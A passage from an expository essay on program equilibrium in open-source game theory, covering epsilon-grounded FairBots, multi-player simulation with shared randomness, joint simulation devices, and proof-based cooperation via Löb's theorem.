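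Only one of the two programs needs to be grounded. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld allows the players to use different values of ε, and one of them can be zero, which makes that player's program the plain simulator. If Alice submits the grounded program with ε = 0.1 and Bob submits the simulator, every second call has a 10% chance of ending the chain. Both programs halt with probability one and cooperate, after an average of 18 simulations for Alice's program and 19 for Bob's. Bob's program still never halts against a copy of itself.

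The grounded program avoids CliqueBot's difficulty with stray spaces, because it responds only to what the opponent does. It also works on opponents whose code is hard to understand. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even though running it is easy. But the grounded program doesn't get CliqueBot to cooperate.

Whether the grounded program is guaranteed to halt also depends on its opponent. Against a program that loops forever regardless of its input, it halts only if it happens to cooperate immediately. It may also never halt against an opponent that simulates it several times before answering, because new simulations can start faster than old ones finish. The same can happen in games with more than two players.

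### How small should ε be?

Suppose computing is free and Alice submits the grounded program. If Bob submits DefectBot, Alice's program cooperates with probability ε, which gives Bob 3, and otherwise it copies DefectBot's defection, which gives him 1. On average he gets

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

If he submits the grounded program too, he gets 2. DefectBot is therefore worse for him if ε is below 1/2 and equally good if ε is 1/2.

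Bob could also try a program that defects only some of the time. Let q be the probability that his program cooperates when it reads Alice's. Her simulation runs the same program on the same input, so the simulated program also cooperates with probability q, provided that it has no way of detecting that it is in a simulation. Alice's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player starts from 1, gains 2 if the opponent cooperates, and gives up 1 by cooperating. Bob's average payoff is

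1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, Bob's expected payoff rises with q and reaches its maximum of 2 when his program always cooperates. No program that halts against Alice's can give Bob a higher payoff, so two grounded programs are in equilibrium.

The limit of 1/2 depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld uses a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the exploited player gets 0. A defector gets 1 + 3ε on average and a cooperator gets 3, so ε can be as high as 2/3. The more the players gain from cooperating, the more often the program can cooperate without simulating the other program.

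Any ε up to the limit gives an equilibrium, but a smaller ε gives less away to defectors.

| ε | Average simulations against a copy | DefectBot's average payoff | The program's average payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1.002 | 0.999 |

Reducing DefectBot's bonus by a factor of ten takes roughly ten times as many simulations when the program plays a copy of itself. The extra simulations occur only against opponents that simulate in return. Against DefectBot, the program never needs more than one simulation, because DefectBot returns its move without simulating anything.

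If computation doesn't reduce players' payoffs, there is no best ε. Whatever positive value Alice picks, a program with half that value does better against DefectBot and equally well against a copy of itself. But at zero the program is the plain simulator again, and two copies never halt. Either player could safely choose zero if they knew that the other's program was grounded, but if each relies on the other to provide the randomness, neither program halts. If each simulation reduces a player's payoff, players have a reason not to make ε too small.

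### Tit-for-tat without repetition

The grounded program closely resembles tit-for-tat in a repeated game. The innermost program in the chain corresponds to a player in the first round, who cooperates, having no earlier move to copy. The program that called it corresponds to a player in the second round and copies the first-round move. The program Alice submitted corresponds to a player in the last round, and only its action counts. Each call ends the chain with probability ε, so the number of rounds has the same distribution as in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round.

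The payoffs also match. With ε = 0.1, the repeated game lasts 10 rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 12, while a player who always cooperates gets an average total of 20. Multiplying these totals by ε gives 1.2 and 2, the payoffs in the program game.

In the repeated games of the previous section, a player who knew the number of rounds could gain by defecting in the last one, and cooperation survived only if counting was costly or impossible. Here, by contrast, a simulated program reads the same source code as the program that determines the real action, and Cooper and colleagues note that it cannot determine how many rounds follow its own. A program that defects in the real match must therefore also defect in the simulation, where its opponent observes the defection.

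Oesterheld generalizes the method to other two-player games by replacing "cooperate" and "copy" with any first move and any rule for replying to the opponent's last move:

```
def grounded_rule(opponent):
    if random() < ε:
        return first_move()
    return reply(opponent(grounded_rule))
```

He proves that such a program inherits properties of the strategy it comes from, including how far an opponent can get ahead of it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets 3 more than tit-for-tat in the first round and the same payoff as tit-for-tat in every later round. In the program game, the gap is 3ε, again the total from the repeated game multiplied by ε.

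In conversation with Filan, Oesterheld also mentioned rules that are slightly more cooperative than the opponent. Suppose each player contributes between 0 and 10 dollars to a shared project, and both programs start at 0 and reply with one dollar more than they saw, up to 10. With ε = 0.1, the chain of simulations is often too short to reach the maximum, and the average contribution is about $5.86. With ε = 0.01, it is about $9.47. A smaller ε raises the average contribution of two such programs, whereas two grounded FairBots cooperate fully at any positive ε.

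The reply can depend only on the opponent's last move. This excludes win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, because that strategy depends on both players' moves. It also excludes grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, because that depends on the whole history. Finding out more would take extra simulations, each of which could start several more.

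This restriction rules out some equilibria even with two players. In a game that Cooper and colleagues describe, Alice has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bob, in which case it doubles to $6. Bob can then be greedy, keeping $4 and returning $2, or charitable, keeping $2 and returning $4. Suppose Alice always sends the money and Bob is greedy about half the time. Her simulation sometimes shows a greedy move and sometimes a charitable one, so her program must send the money after seeing either. But then Bob does better by always being greedy, because Alice's program can't tell from one move whether he is greedy half the time or all the time. Cooper and colleagues' own programs look back over several rounds and can sustain an equilibrium of this kind.

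### Is the back-and-forth wasteful?

When two grounded FairBots meet, the outcome is already fixed as mutual cooperation before either program starts, but with ε = 0.01 they still run an average of 99 simulations each to reach it. In a February 2026 interview, Filan objected that this seemed wasteful, particularly since the programs take longer as ε shrinks, while nothing new happens in the additional rounds.

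Oesterheld largely agreed but replied that the computer doesn't have to carry out the calls one by one. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a machine, already recognise certain patterns and replace them with faster equivalents. A compiler that recognised two grounded programs could draw the length of the chain directly from its probability distribution, take the first move of the innermost program, and apply the replies in order. To draw the length, it would pick a random number u between 0 and 1, divide ln u by ln(1 − ε), and round down. With ε = 0.01 and u = 0.3, this gives a chain of 119 simulations without running any of them. For the grounded FairBot, the compiler wouldn't even need the length, because copying "cooperate" any number of times gives "cooperate".

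This is a good answer for programs that the compiler recognises. No compiler can recognise every program that behaves like a grounded FairBot, for the same reasons that no referee can detect every program that never halts. But the compiler can run the programs it doesn't recognise, so failing to recognise one only takes more time. CliqueBot, by contrast, loses cooperation when it fails to recognise a program equivalent to itself.

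Replacing the long chain with a quick test of the opponent is riskier. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries a program that runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. The program needs at most two nested calls against a grounded FairBot, and it also halts quickly against a copy of itself. But an opponent can exploit it by cooperating only with programs that never look at their opponents. Such an opponent passes the test by cooperating with CooperateBot, then defects against the testing program in the real match. The grounded program is safe from this trick because it runs the opponent against the grounded program itself, as in the real match.

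The post's second attempt is a program that examines its opponent's code instead. It replaces every simulation of itself in that code with the answer "cooperate" and checks whether the opponent could still defect. A grounded FairBot passes this test without any nested simulation. But the examining program fails its own test because its code contains no such simulation to replace, so the analysis gets stuck and two copies defect. Fixing this would require recognising other ways a program can determine what its opponent will do, and the post doesn't give a safe way to do that.

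### Cooperating with CooperateBot

The grounded program also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. This doesn't affect the equilibrium, in which neither player submits CooperateBot, but the program scores lower than it could against careless opponents. Filan also raised this point, and noted that people do submit simple programs to real tournaments.

Oesterheld replied that the right response depends on where the opponent came from. Defecting against a rock with "cooperate" written on it brings no punishment, so there is no reason to cooperate with it. But someone who understands program games might submit CooperateBot as part of a larger scheme. For example, Bob might choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs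 that cooperate with the second, and so on. If Alice's program defects against CooperateBot, it gains 1 when Bob chose CooperateBot but loses 2 when he chose the second program.

The expected gains and losses can be exactly the same as for the grounded FairBot. Suppose Bob chooses CooperateBot with probability ε, the second program with probability ε(1 − ε), the third with probability ε(1 − ε)², and so on. With ε = 0.1, defecting against CooperateBot gains Alice 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average and loses her 0.09 × 2 = 0.18. The same comparison applies to every later program in the list, so if ε is below 1/2, her best reply is to cooperate with all of Bob's programs. Here Bob randomizes before the match, and the programs themselves are deterministic.

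This is a reason to be careful with a CooperateBot submitted by an expert, but few tournament entries are part of such a scheme. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of entries in these tournaments fundamentally don't work, and he agreed that someone who wants to win should mostly try to exploit programs like CooperateBot.

Doing so reliably is difficult. One patch is to defect against any opponent that never reads the other program's source code. Two patched programs still cooperate, since both read the other's code. But the patch does not catch a CooperateBot that reads the code and ignores it, and Oesterheld regards such checks as tricks. Alice's program has to determine whether Bob's would still cooperate if hers defected. In a repeated game, a tit-for-tat player can find out by defecting once and watching the next round, but a program in a one-shot game acts only once. Alice's program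 could run Bob's on DefectBot, but Bob's program would then be reading DefectBot's code instead of hers, and it might treat the two differently.

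## Three or more players: certain to halt, infinite on average

A grounded FairBot runs at most one simulation before it acts, so two of them produce a single chain of calls. With three players, the natural extension is a program that cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs both opponents' programs, cooperating only if both cooperate. Each call that doesn't end immediately starts two more, so the calls form a tree instead of a chain.

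Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma that can serve as a test. Each player who cooperates adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including their own, and each player who defects adds 2 to their own payoff alone. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all submit the extended program.

### When each call starts two more

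The calls behind Alice's action include the first call, the 2(1 − ε) further calls it directly leads to on average, the (2(1 − ε))² more that those lead to on average, and so on. This is a branching process, a model also used to study how surnames spread or die out. The process's behavior depends on whether a call directly leads to more or fewer than one further call on average, and the dividing line is ε = 1/2.

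If ε is above 1/2, each generation of calls is smaller on average than the one before, and the average total is

1 + 2(1 − ε) + (2(1 − ε))² + … = 1/(2ε − 1).

At ε = 1/2, every generation contains one call on average, so the average total number of calls is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

The chance of halting needs a separate calculation. Let h be the probability that a call eventually returns an action. Either it acts at once, or it starts two calls that must both halt, so

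h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). The smaller one is correct, because the chance that the tree has at most a given number of levels of simulation rises with that number but never passes the smaller solution. With ε = 0.1, that solution is 1/9, or about 0.1111. The chance of no simulations is 0.1, the chance of at most one level is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109, and the same formula gives 0.1107 for at most two levels and 0.1110 for at most three.

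| ε | Chance that a call halts | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | infinite |

At ε = 0.1, Alice's program halts only about 11% of the time. The game has a result only if all three programs halt, and because each draws its own random numbers, the chance of that is 1 in 729. Reducing ε, which made the two-player program slower but safer against defectors, makes the three-player program less likely to halt.

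A large ε does not solve the problem either. If Alice switches to DefectBot, Bob's and Carol's programs cooperate only when they act without simulating, so she gets 2 + 2ε on average. She gets 3 by cooperating, so she gains from defecting whenever ε is above 1/2. For the extended program to halt with probability one and also deter DefectBot, ε must therefore be exactly 1/2, and the average number of calls is then infinite. With more players, a finite average requires an even larger ε. With eleven players, ε would have to be above 0.9, so their programs would simulate less than 10% of the time.

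Many runs can be short even when the average is infinite. At ε = 1/2, half of all calls end at once, but about 1 in 125 leads to more than 10,000 calls. At ε = 0.6, the chance of more than 10,000 calls is below 1 in 10⁸⁰. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Unbounded Recursion* (Brázdil, Kiefer and colleagues, 2010) proves that this contrast holds generally in a standard model of recursive programs that toss coins. The chance of a long run falls exponentially with its length if the average running time is finite, and much more slowly, like a power of the length, if it is infinite.

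*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) shows that halting with probability one and having a finite average running time are conditions of opposite logical forms. A program halts with probability one if, for every positive probability, however small, there is some number of steps after which the chance that it is still running is below that probability. Its average running time is finite if there is some single bound that the average number of steps counted never exceeds, however long one keeps counting. A machine that could solve the halting problem still could not decide either condition for every program.

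### Simulating one opponent at random

One way around the tree is to pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests. The calls then form a single chain again, and Cooper and colleagues show that this works in their three-player prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice defects with probability q, and Bob's and Carol's programs each copy whatever they find in their one simulation. Let p be the probability that Bob defects. He simulates Alice or Carol with probability (1 − ε)/2 each, and Carol also defects with probability p, so

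p = (1 − ε)q/2 + (1 − ε)p/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Alice gains q from her own defections and loses 2p from theirs. She is no better off overall as long as ε is at most 1/3.

This works because defecting punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues also describe a game where that knowledge matters. Bob and Carol can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Alice can do nothing, fine Bob 3 and give the money to Carol, or fine Carol 3 and give it to Bob. If both cooperate and Alice does nothing, everyone gets 6.

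Bob gains 5 by defecting. Carol can take away 3 of that by defecting too, and Alice can take away another 3 by fining him, so deterring him takes both punishments. But if Alice's program simulates only Carol's and finds a defection, Alice can't tell whom to fine, because Carol may have defected unprovoked or to punish Bob. Cooper and colleagues prove that no way of dividing a single simulation between Bob and Carol solves this, so Alice's program has to simulate both.

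### A shared list of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues make this possible by changing where the programs get their randomness. Every player's program receives the same infinite list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. A program that runs another must also supply a list, so it controls the randomness of everything it simulates.

The list fixes a depth T, the number of entries before the first one below ε. If ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.91, 0.04, the depth is 3. A program at depth 0 acts at once. At any other depth it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists. In simplified Python:

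```
def grounded_group(programs, numbers):
    T = entries_before_first_below(ε, numbers)
    history = []
    for t in range(1, T + 1):
        shorter = numbers[T + 1 - t:]
        history.append([p(programs, shorter) for p in programs])
    return policy(history)
```

`numbers[k:]` means the list without its first k entries. In the example, the program first runs all three programs on the list that starts at 0.04. That list has depth 0, so they act immediately, and their actions form round one. Next it runs all three on the list that starts at 0.91, which has depth 1. Each works out round one itself, then chooses an action for round two. The list that starts at 0.35 gives round three in the same way. The real action is the policy's choice for round four, given the three simulated rounds.

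The policy can be any computable rule that uses the full record of everyone's moves. It can therefore be grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch, which the two-player grounded programs could not imitate.

To prove that these programs halt, suppose first that they all use the same ε. Each simulation removes at least one entry from the list and never removes the entry that ends the count, so a program at depth T runs only programs at depths 0 to T − 1. Programs at depth 0 halt because they simulate no other program. Programs at depth 1 halt because they run only depth-0 programs, and by induction programs at every finite depth halt. The depth is finite with probability one for the same reason that the two-player chain of calls ends.

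If the players choose different values of ε, the same proof works with the depth calculated from the smallest value. The proof assumes that the policy itself always halts and that comparing a random number with ε takes no time.

The original tree failed because each branch used its own random draws, and with ε below 1/2 new branches could appear faster than old ones ended. With a shared list, all branches end at the same entry.

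### 4,096 runs or 18 simulations

These programs halt with probability one, but without further help they are extraordinarily slow. Suppose three players use ε = 0.1 and the depth is 6. A program at depth T runs three programs at every lower depth, so if R(T) is the number of runs behind one action, counting the first, then

R(T) = 1 + 3(R(0) + R(1) + … + R(T − 1)).

This gives R(0) = 1, R(1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and R(2) = 1 + 3(1 + 4) = 16. Each further level multiplies the number by four, so R(6) = 4⁶ = 4,096.

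Almost all of these runs are repeats. Each depth has only three different computations, one for each player's program on that shortened list, so six lower depths make 18 distinct simulations. A computer that uses memoization, storing each result and looking it up when it is needed again, does only those 18, plus the run that produces the real action.

| Depth | Chance of at least this depth | Runs without storage | Distinct simulations |
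|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 73% | 64 | 9 |
| 6 | 53% | 4,096 | 18 |
| 20 | 12% | 1.1 trillion | 60 |
| 30 | 4% | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 90 |

At a billion runs a second, a game of depth 30 would take about 36 years without storage, and roughly one game in 24 is at least that deep.

The average number of runs is infinite. Depth T has probability 0.1 × 0.9ᵀ and takes 4ᵀ runs, so it adds 0.1 × 3.6ᵀ to the average, and these terms grow without limit. Doubler, the coin-tossing program in the first section, has an infinite average for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have ε below 1/2. The programs allow a wider choice of policies, but their average is infinite even in two-player games, where a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 averages only 9 simulations.

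With storage, the average becomes finite. The mean depth is (1 − ε)/ε, so three players need 27 distinct simulations on average at ε = 0.1 and 297 at ε = 0.01. The policy also takes longer to read a longer history. If its running time grows like the kth power of the number of rounds, Cooper and colleagues' bound on the average total running time grows like (1/ε)ᵏ⁺¹. The average is therefore polynomial in 1/ε for any policy that runs in polynomial time.

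Storing results does not change the probability of halting, which was already one. It also could not help the three-player program at the start of this section, because each simulation there draws fresh random numbers, so stored results cannot be reused.

### Opponents of another kind

Cooper and colleagues prove that if Bob and Carol submit these programs and Alice submits something else, all three still halt with probability one, provided Alice's program meets certain conditions. It must never run itself against Bob's and Carol's programs. When it runs one of theirs in the actual match-up, it must pass on the shared list either whole or with at most c entries removed from the front, for some fixed c. It must start only finitely many simulations and halt whenever they all do. As a technical condition, it must also never run simulations on lists that have no chance of occurring.

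A program that passes the list on unchanged makes no progress through it, which is why such a program is not allowed to run itself. Bob's and Carol's programs make progress because they always shorten the list. With probability one, the list contains c + 1 consecutive entries below ε, though they may be far along. Eventually the shortened list begins with such a run. The first entry of any list Alice's program is then permitted to pass on is below ε, so Bob's and Carol's programs act at once. With ε = 0.1 and c = 2, any given block of three entries qualifies with probability 1 in 1,000.

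Alice might also refuse to halt on purpose. Cooper and colleagues count only replies that halt as possible improvements, which leaves room for blackmail. In the ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma, suppose a program runs its opponent, defects if the opponent cooperates, and loops for ever if the opponent defects. Against CooperateBot, this program gets 3 and CooperateBot gets 0. CooperateBot's player would like to defect, but any program that might defect could make the blackmailing program loop, so it doesn't count as a reply. The pair would therefore pass as an equilibrium, even though defecting guarantees at least 1 against any opponent that halts.

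For their general results about simulation-based programs, Cooper and colleagues rule out such threats by requiring that the programs halt against each other. The programs must also still halt if one player switches to any program that halts wherever the old one did. The blackmailer fails this test because it loops when DefectBot replaces CooperateBot. Their own programs pass because the depth of the simulations depends only on the random numbers and not on the actions the simulations return.

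### Pirates and lawyers

With a shared list, the programs can reach almost any payoffs the players could achieve in a long repeated game. Cooper and colleagues consider payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their actions, at random if necessary, and that give each player strictly more than the others could hold that player down to. They prove that for any such payoffs, if ε is small enough, some equilibrium of their programs yields exactly those payoffs. In the game with fines, for example, all three players can get 6 each.

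An example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces illustrates the value of the shared list. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate takes 14 and leaves them nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a fair split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. A lawyer hired by only one pirate can't stop a defector, so two pirates must act together to punish the third.

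Each program cooperates unless a simulated round contains anything but cooperation, in which case it hires a lawyer. If pirate 1 switches to DefectBot, the other two act immediately with probability ε, and she gets 14. Otherwise they both detect her defection and hire lawyers, and she gets 9. Her average is 9 + 5ε, which is at most 10 if ε is at most 1/5. Cooper and colleagues show that the same limit on ε keeps her average at or below 10 if she switches to any other program that halts against these.

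Without a shared list, each program uses a private one and passes it to the programs it simulates. The halting and running-time results stay the same, but the pirates' simulations no longer match. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, one player may find a defection and punish it, expecting help, while another player's simulation shows everyone cooperating.

Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on an entry just beyond the one that ends the count. All of pirate 2's simulations include this entry, so they show her either always defecting or never defecting. The same is true of pirate 3's simulations, independently of pirate 2's. The chance that both find a defection is at most 9/16. If each hires a lawyer after finding one, pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average, and if each responds by defecting, she gets about 10.66. Both are more than 10, so full cooperation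 is not an equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that obey the rule against refusing to halt and learn about each other only by simulation cannot make full cooperation an equilibrium for the pirates. Let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1's tree of simulations reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects whenever her tree reaches it. Pirate 2's program can detect this only if its own tree reaches depth d + 1, and to deter her it must do so with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect whenever his tree reaches depth d + 1. Deterring him would require pirate 1's tree to reach depth d + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of d.

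Private randomness is enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because it then makes no difference whether the punishers act together. The game with fines has such payoffs. If Bob defects with probability q, he gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so any ε up to 1/6 deters him.

Sometimes one player can also leave the simulating to the other. In the game where Alice can keep $3 or send it to Bob as $6, suppose Bob can now either keep it all (greedy) or return $4 (fair). If Alice's program simulates Bob's once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, Bob does best by being greedy a quarter of the time, which earns him $2.25 on average instead of the $2 he would get by always being fair. If her program runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, a Bob who is greedy with probability q gets (1 − q)²(2 + 4q)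 on average, which is never more than $2. Bob can then submit a program that is always fair and simulates nobody, so Alice's two simulations don't lead to an explosion of further ones.

### Where the shared numbers come from

The players could create a shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues sketch a scheme in which each player writes a random string of binary digits into their program, and the programs combine these strings into one seed for a random number generator. As long as one player chooses their string at random, nobody else can bias the seed. But a finite seed allows only finitely many lists, so the depth has a maximum. A program that could detect that it had reached this maximum could infer that nobody was simulating it and defect safely. To detect this, it might have to generate every possible list, and seeds of 100 binary digits allow about 10³⁰ of them. Cooper and colleagues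 hope that this would take too much computation, which would protect cooperation, but they leave the question open.

The players also have to agree on how to use the numbers, which the original two-player programs don't require. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of randomness and many ways of reading them. If two players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer exactly match a repeated game. If they use different public lists, their programs also halt, but the players are in the same situation as the pirates with private numbers.

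### One simulation for everybody

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) move simulation out of the programs and into a device that all the players share. The device simulates the whole interaction and shows everyone the result before they act. The simulated players have the same device, so they see a simulation too. At each level there is a small probability, say 1%, that the device doesn't run a simulation, and the players at that level must then act immediately.

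This produces one chain of simulated games, however many players there are. With a 1% chance of refusal, the chain has 99 levels on average. With a 10% chance and three players, it averages 9 levels and therefore 27 simulated actions, which is also the average number of distinct simulations that the programs with a shared list need. Storage lets separate programs compute each round only once, as the joint device does from the start.

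The simulated players must also have access to the device. Otherwise, players who saw a simulation would know that they were real and that nobody would react to their choice, so they would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. With nested simulations, a player who sees 20 rounds can't tell whether their own game is a simulation for another one. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the players face the same incentives as in a repeated game that continues after each round with the probability that the device runs a requested simulation, so the same wide range of equilibria follows.

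That range includes bad outcomes. One player could demand the right to defect against a cooperator whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and enforce this by threatening to defect forever. Kovarik and colleagues reply that players must first agree to hand their decision to an agent the device can simulate, and would do so only if they expected to do better with the device than without it. This protects players who can foresee which equilibrium they will get, but the device doesn't determine which one that is.

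## Searching for a proof instead of running the opponent

Grounded programs and shared devices still use simulation but ensure that it ends. A program can also search for a proof of what its opponent will do instead of running the opponent.

A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. The axioms here are usually those of Peano Arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Because source code is a string of symbols, one can encode it as a number and translate statements about what a program does into statements of arithmetic.

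The proof-based FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues call the version with a limit on the length of proofs DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. The limit k is its proof budget, measured in characters.

```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    for text in all_texts_up_to(k):
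        if is_proof(text, "opponent(DupocBot) = cooperate"):
            return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it never gets 0. Against DefectBot, or a program that loops forever, it finds no proof and defects. Against CooperateBot, it cooperates if k is large enough for it to find a short proof that CooperateBot always cooperates. With a smaller k, it defects and gets 3.

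### Certain to halt, hopeless to run

DupocBot can reason about an opponent that reasons about DupocBot without an endless regress, because it doesn't run the opponent. If it did, each program would have to start the other's reasoning again. Instead, DupocBot goes through texts of up to k characters and checks whether each one proves a statement that includes the opponent's code. There are finitely many such texts and each check ends, so the search ends too. It may end without a proof, which is why the program needs its last line.

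The search takes too long because there are so many texts to check. With the 100 printable characters that Critch and colleagues use, a budget of k characters allows about 100ᵏ texts, so each extra character multiplies the work by 100. At a billion checks a second, the search takes ten seconds for 5 characters, 3,200 years for 10, and about 3 × 10²³ years for 20. Ten characters are too few even to prove that DefectBot defects. Critch and colleagues are confident that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be enough to prove it, but the number of texts that long has about two billion digits.

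DupocBot therefore has a fixed limit on its running time and is useless in practice if it searches this way. The ε-grounded FairBot has no such limit, yet with ε = 0.1 it needs only nine simulations on average against a copy. Duclaux and colleagues work out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them, and never run the proof searches.

Critch and colleagues reply that the search doesn't have to follow alphabetical order. If the first text on the list is the right proof, two DupocBots finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a DupocBot with a well-guided search could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer. This is plausible for opponents that the designer anticipated. But when no proof exists, as against DefectBot, the program has to go through the whole list, whatever the order.

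DupocBot cooperates if a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists within its budget. This is clear from its code, and the argument for cooperation below relies on it. The program could save time by stopping as soon as it finds a proof that the opponent defects, but then the argument would also require showing that no such proof turns up first.

### Why two DupocBots cooperate

When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what would happen, and about 95% predicted that the searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect. The usual reasoning is that a proof would have to show that the other program finds a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on, which no finite text could contain.

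For large enough k this is wrong, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P" and ⊢ P for the fact that the system proves P. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if a system proves that "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P. Let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P means that the system has no proof of 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

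Let C be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, and ignore the budget for now. If C has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, so □C → C. The system can verify this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it proves C. The proof that both programs are looking for therefore exists.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how this avoids the regress. It uses a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Logicians can construct such a sentence with the same trick that lets a program contain a description of its own text.

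1. By construction, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → C.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. A few more lines turn it into a proof of □Ψ → C.
3. Checking the proof of Ψ line by line gives a proof of □Ψ.
4. Together, the proofs from steps 2 and 3 give a proof of C. So □Ψ → □C.
5. The programs' code gives □C → C, so □Ψ → C.
6. But □Ψ → C is equivalent to Ψ, so the steps so far amount to a proof of Ψ.
7. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and step 5 gives C.

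The argument relies on only one fact about the programs, which is that a program cooperates if it finds a proof (step 5). It does not involve following either program's search from beginning to end.

The two programs don't need to be copies. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two different versions of FairBot. Let A be "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's". The code gives □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, and so "A and B" is true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B". The programs can therefore cooperate even if they are written in different languages or differ by a stray space.

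Two DupocBots are also in equilibrium, as long as searching doesn't reduce the players' payoffs. Each gets 2, and a player who switches to a program that defects gets 1, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both consistent with the code of plain simulators. Here the code determines the outcome, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues also consider the reverse, CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. It sounds more generous than DupocBot and never exploits a cooperator. But a proof that two CupodBots defect against each other would make them defect, so by the same theorem they do, and each gets 1.

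### How large the budget must be

Barasz and colleagues let FairBot consider proofs of any length. As Oesterheld notes, this FairBot isn't a program in the usual sense, since no program can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Barasz and colleagues instead treat each agent as a formula of arithmetic, whose truth determines the agent's action. An ordinary program can still calculate what many of these agents do against one another, because their actions depend only on a simple logic of provability.

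Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for programs with a budget, where every step above must fit within a limited number of characters. Critch assumes that the proof system can describe any computable function, allows abbreviations, and can write the number k in about log k characters, as ordinary digits do. For step 3, he also assumes that if a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove this fact in at most E(n) characters, for some computable function E. He expects E to be roughly proportional to n in practice, since checking a proof takes time proportional to its length.

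Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about programs with budget k. Critch's theorem is:

if ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some threshold K, ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

The function f must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. For two DupocBots, f(k) is simply k.

The proof's length grows with the logarithm of k because one general argument of fixed length covers all budgets. Applying it to a particular budget k requires writing k down, which takes only as many characters as k has digits. Suppose, for illustration, that the complete proof takes a million characters plus 1,000 for each binary digit of k. A budget of a million characters is then slightly too small, but 1.02 million is enough. With a budget of a billion, the proof is still only 1.03 million characters long.

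The self-referring sentence Ψ needs a limit too. It becomes "if Ψ has a proof of at most g characters, then the programs cooperate", where g is well below k. With a budget of 10¹² and E(n) = 10n, Critch's formula makes g about two million. Step 3 then takes up to 20 million characters, and the whole proof of cooperation takes about 22 million plus some overhead, so both programs would find it. The proof of Ψ must also fit into g characters, which it does once k is large enough.

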